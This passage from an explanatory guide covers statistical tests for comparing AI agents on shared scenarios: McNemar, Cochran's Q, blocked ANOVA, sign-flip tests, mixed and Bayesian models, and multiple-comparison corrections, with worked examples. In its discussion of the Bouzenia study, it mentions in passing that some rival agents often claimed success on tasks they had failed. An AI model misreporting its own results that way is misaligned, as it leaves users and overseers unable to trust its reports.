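In the running example, agent A succeeded in 28 of 40 runs and agent B in 20 of 40. The pooled chi-squared statistic is 3.33, with a p-value of 0.07. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11. Every expected count is at least 16, so the chi-squared approximation is adequate, but both tests assume independent runs, and the 80 runs here are not independent.

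Pooling repeated runs overstates the evidence, as it does for a single agent's score. Testing both agents on the same scenarios has the opposite effect, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out when we compare their scores.

We can work out which error is larger. Suppose both agents have the same variance between scenarios, $\sigma_b^2$, and the same variance within scenarios, $\sigma_w^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their true success rates across scenarios. With $n$ scenarios and $T$ runs of each, the variance of the difference between their scores, for scenarios in general, is

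$$\frac{2\sigma_b^2(1-r)}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

The pooled test instead assumes roughly $2(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)/(nT)$, which is too small when $r$ is below $1 - 1/T$ and too large when $r$ is above it. This threshold is 0.8 with five runs per scenario. With one run it is 0, so a pooled test of two agents that tend to fail the same scenarios is too cautious.

The same scenarios are hard for both A and B. Their observed success rates have a correlation of 0.90 across scenarios, which is probably an underestimate because the rates still contain random noise. The pooled p-value of 0.07 is therefore likely to be too high.

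For an example of the opposite error, suppose two other agents get the same result every time they repeat a scenario. One solves six of the eight scenarios and the other solves four, but only two scenarios are solved by both. Pooling the runs gives 30 successes out of 40 against 20 out of 40, with a p-value of 0.02. But the repeats add no information beyond the first run of each scenario. The first agent solved four scenarios that the second failed, and the second solved two that the first failed, a difference that could easily be luck.

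If only these eight scenarios matter, the evaluator can use all 80 runs without treating the scenarios as interchangeable. The exact Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test does this by comparing two groups within separate strata, here the scenarios. The evaluator shuffles the ten results within each scenario, assigns five to each agent and adds up each agent's successes. The agents end up at least eight successes apart in 2.7% of shuffles, so the p-value is 0.027. That is reasonable evidence that A is better on these eight scenarios, but it doesn't extend to new ones.

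### McNemar's test for agents on the same scenarios

McNemar's test treats each scenario as a pair of results, one from each agent. It uses only the discordant scenarios, which one agent solved and the other did not, because a scenario that both solved or both failed doesn't show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved a given discordant scenario.

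Let $b$ be the number that only the first agent solved, $c$ the number that only the second solved, and $m = b + c$. The exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{m}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m,$$

or 1 if $b = c$. In the example where one agent won on four scenarios and the other on two, this gives 0.69.

With $m$ discordant scenarios, the exact McNemar test's smallest possible p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^m$, which is 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. The test therefore needs at least six discordant scenarios to reach the 0.05 level, and with exactly six, the same agent must succeed on all of them. In an eight-scenario test, the agents must disagree on at least three quarters of the scenarios to reach that level.

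McNemar's test also needs a single result per scenario from each agent, but A and B each have five. One option is to count a scenario as solved if the agent succeeded in most of its runs. By that rule, A solves scenarios 1 to 6, and B solves 1, 2, 3 and 5. Only scenarios 4 and 6 are discordant, and the p-value is 0.5.

The runs gave much stronger evidence than this. A did better on five scenarios and worse on none, but three of those five count as ties under the majority rule. On scenario 7, for example, A succeeded twice and B never did, but both count as failing. A lead of 3 to 2 also counts the same as a lead of 5 to 0.

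Pairing individual runs does not solve the problem. If we match A's first run on each scenario with B's first run, and so on, we get 40 pairs. Only A succeeded in ten of them and only B in two, which gives a p-value of 0.039. But nothing connects A's first run to B's first run, and reordering the runs within each scenario can move the p-value anywhere from 0.008 to 0.057 without changing how well either agent did. The 40 pairs are also no more independent than the runs were.

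### Exact or mid-p McNemar

The exact McNemar test is even more conservative than Fisher's. If two equally good agents disagree on about half of eight scenarios, the test produces a false positive only 0.4% of the time.

The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) uses the example of a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed an airway problem and one no longer had it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

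They then calculated false-positive rates at the 0.05 level for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and strength of association, with 10 to 100 pairs:

| McNemar test | Average, 10 to 30 pairs | Average, all sizes | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 2.1% | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Chi-squared approximation | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The mid-p version's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, although its construction doesn't guarantee this. The approximation, which compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with the chi-squared distribution, exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by much. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p and advise against ever reporting the exact test.

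Their smallest tests had ten pairs. For eight scenarios, a direct calculation gives a mid-p false-positive rate of at most 1.8% if equally good agents disagree on no more than half the scenarios. That condition is met whenever success by one agent doesn't make success by the other less likely, as one would expect. The mid-p version can also give a p-value below 0.05 with only five discordant scenarios, if one agent wins them all.

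Arawjo reached the same recommendation from simulations of small AI evaluations. The mid-p test found 33% of real differences with a false-positive rate of 1.9%, while the exact test found 28% with a rate of 1.0%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test found 35%, but he preferred mid-p partly because it agreed more often with the confidence interval his package reports with it. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for assessing clinical AI, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small and moderate samples.

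Arawjo's simulations also show that ignoring the pairing reduces power. He compared two Bayesian intervals for the difference between two systems tested on the same items. The one that used the pairing detected 24% of real differences, while the one that treated the systems' results as independent detected 15%.

Neither version of McNemar's test measures the size of the difference. To estimate it, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts before applying a normal-approximation formula. For the majority results of A and B, the interval runs from −17 to 57 percentage points.

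### Cochran's Q for three or more agents

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to $k$ agents on the same scenarios. If agent $j$ solves $C_j$ scenarios and $R_i$ agents solve scenario $i$, then

$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left[k\sum_j C_j^2 - \left(\sum_j C_j\right)^2\right]}{k\sum_i R_i - \sum_i R_i^2}.$$

If the agents are equally good, $Q$ approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With two agents, the test reduces to the approximate McNemar test. Scenarios that all agents solve or all agents fail do not affect $Q$.

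Suppose a third agent, C, solves only scenarios 1 and 3. By the majority rule, the three agents solve six, four and two scenarios. Then $Q = 48/8 = 6$, and the approximate p-value is 0.0498, just under the cutoff.

The agents' results differ on only four scenarios, so we can check this by counting. Two agents solved scenario 2, two solved scenario 5, and one agent solved each of scenarios 4 and 6. The successes in each scenario can be assigned in three ways, which makes 81 arrangements in total. Six are as lopsided as the observed one, and none is more so. The exact p-value is 6/81, or 0.074, so the result isn't significant after all. An evaluator should use the exact calculation when agents differ on so few scenarios.

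A significant $Q$ means only that the agents are not all equally good. Identifying which ones differ requires a McNemar test on each pair, with a correction for multiple comparisons.

### A study with 35 tasks

Bouzenia and colleagues used both Fisher's and McNemar's tests on results from the 35 software-analysis tasks discussed earlier. They wanted to show that their own agent, AnalysisAgent, beat RAG-Agent, Mini-SWE-Agent and ExecutionAgent. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of four language models, and a person checked one of the three runs.

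One-sided Fisher tests compared the agents' success counts in the hand-checked results, pooled across the four models to give 140 results per agent. AnalysisAgent succeeded in 79% of cases, ExecutionAgent in 57%, Mini-SWE-Agent in 37% and RAG-Agent in 10%. All three comparisons had p-values below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests.

One-sided exact McNemar tests compared AnalysisAgent's own claims of success with those of each rival agent, separately for each model. AnalysisAgent was significantly ahead of ExecutionAgent with every model, but not of the other two agents, which often claimed success when they had failed.

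McNemar's test suits agents that attempt the same tasks, but here it was applied to the less reliable outcome. Fisher's test was applied to the more reliable outcome, but it treats the two agents' results as unrelated and counts each task four times, once per model. These two errors bias the p-values in opposite directions, as in the running example, so the reported values could be too high or too low.

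Bouzenia and colleagues also report a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which again favours AnalysisAgent. They stratified it by the four models, so it accounts for some models being better than others but not for some tasks being harder. Stratifying by the 35 tasks would have accounted for differences in task difficulty, which are the larger problem.

A simpler analysis would have been a McNemar test for each model on the hand-checked results, since there is exactly one such result per agent, task and model. The success rates give only a range for the number of discordant tasks, those on which exactly one agent succeeded. With Gemini-3-Flash, AnalysisAgent failed two tasks and ExecutionAgent failed eight. If ExecutionAgent also failed those two, the discordant tasks split 6 to 0. If it failed neither, they split 8 to 2. The table gives the range of p-values for each model, with Fisher's test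 on the same 35 tasks for comparison. All p-values are one-sided and uncorrected.

| Model | AnalysisAgent | ExecutionAgent | Fisher | McNemar, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 54% | 40% | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 54% | 0.07 | 0.008 to 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 57% | 0.001 | 0.0002 to 0.004 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94% | 77% | 0.04 | 0.016 to 0.055 |

The lead over ExecutionAgent is clear with DeepSeek-V3.2 and less certain with the other models, though the difference is in the same direction for all of them. The DeepSeek lead is partly due to the model often returning empty responses, which ExecutionAgent's software couldn't handle. The leads over Mini-SWE-Agent and especially RAG-Agent are so large overall that the choice of test hardly matters.

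The paper doesn't explain how it reduced three runs per task to the single result that McNemar's test needs. With Gemini-3-Flash, ExecutionAgent claimed success on 86% of tasks on average, so in a typical run it did not claim success on about five. Even if AnalysisAgent claimed success on every task, the one-sided p-value would be 1/32, or about 0.03, but the reported value is below 0.001. That value could come from one unusually bad run, since ExecutionAgent's rate had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, or from treating the three runs of each task as separate pairs, which would make the p-value too small.

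Bouzenia and colleagues report no statistical test for some of the paper's smaller claims. AnalysisAgent uses a language model to judge whether its work is finished. When they replaced that judge with a different model, success fell from 89% to 80% in a single run of the 35 tasks, a net loss of three tasks. They concluded that the benefit did not come from using a different model as judge. The two-sided exact McNemar p-value for a net difference of three is at least 0.25, so the fall is very weak evidence that the replacement judge was worse.

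The 35 tasks also combine only seven analysis tools with ten software projects, and Bouzenia and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are not independent. None of the tests above allows for this, so their results are weaker evidence about new tools than about these seven. AnalysisAgent's builders also designed it to fix weaknesses they had seen in the other agents on this kind of task, and no test can correct for that advantage.

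## Comparing mean scores: ANOVA and its alternatives

Comparing mean scores keeps the information that the majority rule discards and also works for correctness scores, which are fractions. The usual method is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between the agents' means with the variation within each agent's scores.

The running example uses each agent's mean score over five runs of each scenario. Averaging the runs first keeps the analysis from treating them as independent results. Agent A's means are 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and agent B's are 1, 0.8, 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.

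### One-way ANOVA

One-way ANOVA treats each agent's scores as a separate group. With $k$ agents and $n$ scenarios each, let $Y_{ij}$ be agent $j$'s mean on scenario $i$, $\bar Y_j$ the agent's overall mean and $\bar Y$ the mean of all the scores. The test statistic is

$$F = \frac{n\sum_j(\bar Y_j-\bar Y)^2/(k-1)}{\sum_j\sum_i(Y_{ij}-\bar Y_j)^2/(kn-k)}.$$

For agents A and B, the calculation goes as follows:

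1. The agents' means are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall mean is 0.6. The sum of squares between agents is $8 \times (0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.16$, with one degree of freedom.
2. The squared distances of A's eight scores from 0.7 add up to 0.88. B's distances from 0.5 add up to 1.20. The sum of squares within agents is therefore 2.08, with 14 degrees of freedom.
3. Dividing 2.08 by 14 gives 0.149, the error variance.
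4. $F = 0.16/0.149 = 1.08$. If the agents are equally good, a value at least this large has a probability of 0.32.

With two groups, one-way ANOVA is equivalent to an ordinary two-sample t-test. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −21 to 61 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether A is better.

The error variance is so large because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Both agents always solved scenario 1 and never solved scenario 8, and one-way ANOVA counts that difference as random variation within each agent, even though A and B faced the same scenarios. One-way ANOVA would be the right analysis if they had faced two separate sets, since one agent might then have got the easier set.

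### Scenarios as blocks

A blocked ANOVA removes the differences between scenarios from the error. It estimates an average for each agent and each scenario, and the error is only the variation those averages don't explain.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.16 | 1 | 0.160 |
| Scenario | 1.96 | 7 | 0.280 |
| Residual | 0.12 | 7 | 0.017 |

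Scenario difficulty accounts for 1.96 (94%) of the 2.08 that one-way ANOVA treated as error. $F$ is now $0.160/0.017 = 9.33$ on 1 and 7 degrees of freedom, and the p-value falls from 0.32 to 0.018.

A paired t-test gives the same answer. A's lead on the eight scenarios is 0, 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.065. Dividing the mean by the standard error gives $t = 3.06$, whose square is 9.33. The confidence interval for the lead is now 5 to 35 points.

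Blocking uses up seven degrees of freedom, which raises the value of $F$ needed for significance from 4.60 to 5.59. This drawback is small, and blocking is worthwhile whenever the same scenarios tend to be hard for both agents, as they usually are.

### Flipping signs

The paired t-test assumes that A's leads are roughly normally distributed, but these eight leads take only three values. With so few values, the assumption can fail badly. If A had led by exactly one run on every scenario, the standard error and the p-value would both be zero, which is absurd for only eight scenarios.

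A sign-flip permutation test doesn't assume that the differences between two agents' scores are normally distributed. If agents A and B are equally good, A is as likely to lead by 0.4 on any scenario as B is. We can therefore flip the signs of the leads at random many times and count how often the average lead is at least as far from zero as the one we observed.

Three of the leads are zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing. The other five can have $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs. Only two combinations, all positive and all negative, give an average as far from zero as 0.2. The p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

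With three ties, the sign-flip test's p-value could not have been lower. Like the exact McNemar test, the sign-flip test needs at least six scenarios on which the agents' scores differ to reach the 0.05 level. The t-test gets below 0.05 because it uses the sizes of the five leads and assumes that the score differences are normally distributed, but five leads are too few to check that assumption.

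The sign flips have to be applied to independent units. *ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how agents use the outcomes of earlier actions, has 48 replicates, each containing many related tasks. It averages the tasks within each replicate and then flips the sign of that average. Flipping each task separately would have treated related tasks as independent, the same mistake as in the pooled tests.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does the same with ranks. It ranks the leads by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones, so one huge lead counts only as the largest. With five leads in A's favour and none in B's, the exact p-value is again 0.0625, as it is for the sign test, which ignores size. Software that uses a normal approximation for the Wilcoxon test, without a continuity correction, gives 0.038 for the same data. With so few scenarios, an evaluator should check which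 version the software used.

The choice among these tests matters less on larger sets. In Arawjo's simulated comparisons of fractional scores, the paired t-test, the Wilcoxon test and a permutation test all had average false-positive rates just under 5% on sets of 20 to 100 items. Each found about 54% of the real differences, while the sign test found 44%. He recommends Wilcoxon for such scores, partly because it does not assume normality and many researchers already know it.

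### Nine p-values from one data set

Together with the tests on counts, these analyses have now produced nine different p-values for the same 80 runs.

| Test | p-value | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked ANOVA or paired t-test | 0.018 | Is A better on scenarios of this kind? | Leads are independent and roughly normal |
| Exact Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel | 0.027 | Is A better on these eight scenarios? | Runs of the same scenario are interchangeable if the agents are equal |
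| Wilcoxon, normal approximation | 0.038 | Is A better on scenarios of this kind? | A smooth curve fits five ranked leads |
| McNemar on 40 matched runs | 0.039 | No clear question | The arbitrary matching means something, and the pairs are independent |
| Sign-flip, exact Wilcoxon or sign test | 0.0625 | Is A better on scenarios of this kind? | Leads are independent and, if the agents are equal, equally likely in either direction |
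| Pooled chi-squared | 0.07 | Would A do better on 40 unrelated runs each? | All 80 runs are independent |
| Pooled Fisher | 0.11 | The same | The same |
| One-way ANOVA on scenario means | 0.32 | Is A better, if each agent had its own scenarios? | Two separate samples of scenarios |
| Exact McNemar on majority results | 0.5 | Does A solve more scenarios in most of its runs? | Scenarios are independent, and the size of a lead is unimportant |

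Four of the nine p-values are below 0.05, so an evaluator could get the result they wanted by choosing the test, without faking anything. They could report 0.018 if they wanted A to win, and defend the paired t-test with good arguments, or report 0.32 if they wanted a tie and call it cautious.

The evaluator has to choose the test before seeing the scores, because a test with a 5% false-positive rate keeps that rate only if the evaluator would have used it whatever the results were. An evaluator who runs several tests and keeps the smallest p-value gets a false positive whenever any of the tests produces one.

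Some of the choices are wrong for this design. The pooled tests don't account for the scenarios, one-way ANOVA doesn't account for the agents sharing them, and matching runs by number is meaningless. For conclusions about these eight scenarios alone, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is suitable. For conclusions about scenarios of this kind, the sign-flip test is safer with so few scenarios, but the paired t-test is reasonable if the evaluator committed to it in advance. The evidence for A is then close to the usual cutoff, and reporting that is more useful than calling the result "significant" or "not significant".

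### When agent scores break the assumptions

ANOVA assumes that scores are independent and that their errors are roughly normal with equal variance. Independence matters most. Averaging repeated runs removes the dependence among those runs, but not the dependence among scenarios that share a source.

The equal-variance assumption fails because the variance of a success rate depends on the rate itself. Over five runs the variance is $p(1-p)/5$, so the standard deviation is 22 points when $p$ is 50%, 13 points when it is 90%, and zero when it is 100%. Better agents therefore tend to have steadier scores. One-way ANOVA is fairly robust to unequal variances when every agent has the same number of scenarios, but much less so when the numbers differ. A blocked ANOVA of three or more agents also assumes sphericity, which means that the difference between two agents' scores has the same variance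 across scenarios for every pair of agents. With two agents there is only one pair, so sphericity always holds.

Applying ANOVA directly to 0s and 1s does little harm in itself. For the 80 pooled runs, ANOVA gives a p-value of 0.069 and the chi-squared test gives 0.068. The two are nearly the same calculation, because the chi-squared statistic is the number of runs multiplied by the share of the variance between agents.

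With eight scenarios and one run per scenario, the paired t-test has a false positive rate of 5.5%, close to the intended 5%, when two equally good agents disagree on about half the scenarios. But individual p-values can be far off. When one agent wins on four scenarios and ties on the other four, the t-test gives p = 0.033, while the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125.

ANOVA on 0s and 1s is much less reliable when successes or failures are rare. Suppose one agent deletes a file by mistake in three of 40 independent runs and another does so in none of 40. ANOVA gives a p-value of 0.08, and Fisher's test gives 0.24.

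ANOVA on success rates can also mislead when the evaluator asks whether a change helps one agent more than another. Suppose a new prompt raises one agent from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93%. The weaker agent's gain is more than three times as large in percentage points, but the two gains are about the same in log-odds. In 2008 the psycholinguist Florian Jaeger warned that ANOVA on proportions can produce spurious results of this kind, even after the arcsine-square-root transformation traditionally used to even out the variances, and he recommended logistic models instead. A buyer may still care more about percentage points, so the evaluator should state which scale the claim refers to.

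### Splitting failures from scores

A few terrible runs can also distort an analysis of partial scores. Suppose an agent scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and −3 on the same task. The variance is 0.003 without the last run and 2.8 with it. Because ANOVA squares deviations, one bad run can hide differences between mean scores.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. They varied the model, time limit, instructions and two other settings, and ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times per task. The scores had no useful lower limit, so an agent that used its tools wrongly could do much worse than a trivial guess.

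Their solution is a two-part analysis, also called a hurdle model. A run clears the hurdle if it beats the trivial score by a set margin. They report the share of runs that failed to clear it, with a Wilson interval, and apply ANOVA only to the runs that did. On the three tasks where the specialist tool was better than the model alone, differences between configurations accounted for 39% of the variance among all completed runs and 46% among the runs that cleared the hurdle.

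The split does not always make differences between configurations clearer. On the one task where the right move was to ignore the tool, the configurations' share fell from 29% to 7%. Nearly every run used the tool, so there was little reason to expect the runs that cleared the hurdle to differ by configuration. Failures were also not always rare. On the galaxy task, 54% of completed runs failed to clear the hurdle, so the failure rate is the main result there and the scores of the remaining runs are secondary.

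Keeping only the runs that cleared the hurdle can also bias the estimate, as Wiedmann and colleagues acknowledge, so they report both versions. The risk is greater when comparing two agents. If A scores 0.4 on a hard scenario and B fails the hurdle there, the scenario lowers A's average in the second part but doesn't change B's, so B can look better because it failed completely. Unfinished runs have a similar effect, and about a fifth of the runs in this study ran out of time and received no score. Evaluators who use the two-part analysis should therefore report both parts for each agent.

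### Scenarios as fixed or random

In ANOVA, scenarios are a fixed factor if the evaluator cares only about the ones tested, and a random factor if they stand for a larger population. The test divides the agent's effect by the variation between runs of the same scenario if scenarios are fixed, and by the variation in one agent's lead over the other from scenario to scenario if they are random. The second kind of variation includes the first.

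Confusing fixed with random scenarios can make a difference between agents look certain when there is little evidence that it extends to new scenarios. The two perfectly consistent agents from the discussion of pooling solved six and four of the eight scenarios. Their results don't vary between runs, so if the scenarios are treated as fixed, the difference is certain. If they are treated as random, a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.45. Both answers are correct, but only the second applies beyond the eight scenarios tested.

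Psychologists debated this problem decades before language-model agents existed. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised experiments that compared, for example, reading times for two kinds of words. Researchers generalised the results to the whole language, although their statistical tests allowed only for differences between readers, not for differences between words of the same kind. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A different set of words might have given a different result, however many people took part.

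In simulations reported by Forster and Dickinson in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for variation in only readers or only words had, in extreme cases, a false-positive rate at least ten times the intended one. At that rate, a 5% test would give a false positive in at least half of comparisons where there is no true difference.

Many researchers responded by running one ANOVA across readers and another across words, and accepting a result if both were significant. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains why this does not work either: the correct test, which combines both sources of variation, can still be non-significant. Clark's substitute for it was

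$$\min F' = \frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2},$$

where $F_1$ comes from the analysis across readers and $F_2$ from the one across words. If both are 6, each is significant with a large sample, at about 0.01. But $\min F'$ is 3, with a p-value of about 0.08. Forster and Dickinson found the combined test very conservative when words, or readers' responses to the treatment, vary little.

A simple agent test is easier to analyse than Clark's experiments, where every reader saw many words and both readers and words were random factors. In the agent test, agent A's third run on scenario 1 has nothing in common with its third run on scenario 2, so scenarios are the only random factor crossed with the agents, and the blocked ANOVA on scenario means is the right test. There are again two random factors, as in Clark's experiments, if the evaluator also samples something else, such as simulated customers who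 each bring every task to every agent.

*On the use of multilevel modeling as an alternative* (2007) gives one good reason to treat scenarios as fixed, which is that the experimenter may have controlled the variation between items. The corresponding case in agent testing is a lead that does not depend on the scenario, and A's lead over B may be one. With five runs per scenario, run-to-run variation alone should give the eight leads a variance of about 0.05, and their actual variance is only 0.034. There is no sign that A's lead changes from scenario to scenario, though with only eight scenarios such changes could easily go undetected. The standard error in the paired t-test may also be slightly too small by chance. It is 6.5 points, but run-to-run variation alone predicts 7.9, which would make A's lead 2.5 standard errors instead of 3.1.

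### Logistic mixed models

A mixed model contains both fixed and random effects. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argued for including people and language materials as random effects in the same model, which removes the need for separate analyses. Jaeger's paper, from the same year, recommended the logistic version for yes-or-no outcomes. For two agents it is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta x_j + u_i + v_i x_j.$$

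Here $p_{ij}$ is agent $j$'s chance of solving scenario $i$, and $x_j$ is 1 for A and 0 for B. The random effect $u_i$ is how easy the scenario is, and $v_i$ is how much A's advantage on that scenario differs from its usual advantage $\beta$. In the model, $u_i$ and $v_i$ follow normal distributions whose variances are estimated from the data. The model uses all 80 runs without treating them as independent, and it can handle missing runs or unequal numbers of runs.

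$\beta$ describes the advantage within a scenario, which can be larger than the advantage across pooled runs. When all runs are pooled, A's odds of success are 28 to 12 and B's are even, so the odds ratio is 2.3. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a standard estimate of the ratio within scenarios, is 6.7. Both ratios are correct, but the pooled one is smaller because it includes scenarios that both agents always solve or always fail, where even a large advantage cannot show.

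NIST recommends considering such models for benchmarks, and tested them on results from 22 language models. When the statistical model's assumptions held, it gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals. It also estimated the difficulty of each question, which can expose faulty ones. But two agents on eight scenarios provide much less information about difficulty than 22 language models answering the same large set of questions.

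With eight scenarios, the estimated variance of $v_i$ is often exactly zero, because there is too little data to distinguish small changes in A's advantage from luck. Software then calculates the standard error of $\beta$ as if the advantage were the same on every possible scenario. On scenarios 1, 3 and 8, each agent either always succeeded or always failed, so taken alone these scenarios imply log-odds of plus or minus infinity, and only the assumed normal distribution keeps the estimates finite. With so little data, a mixed model rests on more assumptions that nobody can check than a paired t-test does.

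### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian version of the mixed model adds prior distributions for the unknown variances. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework, presents this model as a way to analyse small data sets, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

The main tool is partial pooling, which pulls each scenario's estimate towards the average. In five runs, A never solved scenario 8, but its true success rate there is probably not exactly zero. Suppose we model A's success rates as draws from a beta distribution with A's mean of 70% and its estimated intraclass correlation of 0.45. The estimate for scenario 8 then rises from 0% to about 14%, and the estimate for scenario 1 falls from 100% to about 94%.

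How far to pull each scenario's estimate toward the overall mean depends on how much scenarios differ, which is hard to estimate from eight scenarios. The confidence interval for A's intraclass correlation ran from about 0.15 to 0.8. The estimate for scenario 8 would be 37% at the low end of that interval and 3% at the high end. A Bayesian model averages over the possible correlations, weighting each by the prior and by how well it fits the data. With only eight scenarios, the prior has a lot of influence.

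The example priors in *HiBayES* show how strong that influence could be. In the first example, Luettgau and colleagues compare a model's results on coding and reasoning questions. Their prior puts 95% of its probability on a standard deviation between subjects below 0.2 in log-odds, or about five percentage points near a 50% success rate. The model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and the data, about 8,000 answers, easily outweighed the prior. Data from eight scenarios would outweigh it less easily, and A's success rates range from 0% to 100%.

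Luettgau and colleagues argue that explicit priors at least let other researchers criticise the assumptions, and they recommend checking what data a prior would predict before fitting the model. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide for language researchers, likewise recommends reporting the full model and its priors.

The agent example in *HiBayES* is far larger than eight scenarios, with 11,650 results on GAIA's 165 tasks and about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1. An ordinary binomial model handles this pattern badly. A beta-binomial model handles it better because it draws each task's success rate from a shared beta distribution, which can put most of its weight near 0 and 1. According to UK AISI's own short account of *HiBayES*, the beta-binomial model fitted the data better than the binomial one.

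Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics test and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. They added a beta-binomial term to the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on an agent's ability minus a task's difficulty. This improved the fit markedly because repeated results varied more than ability and difficulty could explain. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends the idea by treating different prompts as the units that vary, so an evaluator can estimate from few attempts how sensitive a system is to wording.

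*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with simpler intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps changed a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's when the amount of data changed. This stability is an advantage over a bootstrap, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

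Resampling at every level is an alternative that avoids priors. For agents that operate ordinary software, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends drawing scenarios at random from each app, then drawing runs within each scenario, and recalculating the score each time. This accounts for the grouping of runs within scenarios and scenarios within apps, but like other bootstraps it needs more than a handful of scenarios to work well.

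### Three or more agents

An evaluator comparing several agents can test whether they differ at all or which ones differ. ANOVA's $F$-test is for the first question and works with any number of agents. The Friedman test does the same using ranks.

Suppose agent C, which solved only scenarios 1 and 3 in most of its runs, succeeded 3, 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 times on the eight scenarios. The Friedman test ranks the agents within each scenario, with 3 for the best, and gives tied agents the average of their ranks. The rank sums are 22 for A, 16 for B and 10 for C. If $r_{ij}$ is agent $j$'s rank on scenario $i$ and $R_j$ is its rank sum, the statistic is

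$$\frac{(k-1)\sum_j\left(R_j - n(k+1)/2\right)^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}^2 - nk(k+1)^2/4} = \frac{2 \times 72}{12} = 12.$$

The agents are clearly not all equal. The chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.0025. Of the 17,496 ways to shuffle the ranks within the scenarios, only six are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 0.0003.

We need to test each pair of agents to find out which ones differ, and every extra test raises the chance of a false positive. Three agents make three pairs, and ten make 45. If all ten agents were equal and the 45 tests were independent, there would be a 90% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Tests that share agents are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. The usual corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false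 positive among all the comparisons.

Bonferroni's correction multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is not significant. Shaffer's correction also uses the logical relations between the hypotheses. Suppose we compare three mean scores, A, B and C, and reject the hypothesis that A equals C. At most one of the two remaining hypotheses can then be true, because A would equal C if both A and C equalled B. The two remaining p-values therefore need no correction.

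| Comparison | Sign-flip p-value | Holm | Shaffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| A and B | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| B and C | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

A is significantly better than C. B could be level with either of them.

The Romano-Wolf procedure resamples whole scenarios, keeping all the agents' scores on each scenario together, and records the largest difference that chance produces between any two agents. It gains power by accounting for how the comparisons overlap, but it needs enough scenarios to resample. In tests on real pass-or-fail results with ten items, Arawjo found a family-wise error rate of 7.8% for Romano-Wolf and 0.4% for Shaffer. He recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. If any agent has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, he recommends Shaffer for every comparison.

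The choice of correction matters less than the number of comparisons. In his simulations with fractional scores, the chance of separating the best system from all the others was 39% with Bonferroni, 41% with Holm and 42% with Shaffer or Romano-Wolf. The popular combination of a Friedman test and Nemenyi's follow-up test reached 36% on those scores, but only 8% on pass-or-fail results, compared with 23% for Shaffer.

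With eight scenarios, comparing too many agents can make a significant result impossible. The sign-flip test's smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. Five agents make ten pairs, and ten times 0.0078 is 0.078, which is above 0.05. Corrections that multiply p-values therefore can't produce a significant result, even if one agent beats another on every scenario. An evaluator who only wants to know whether four new agents beat the current one needs to plan only four comparisons instead of ten.

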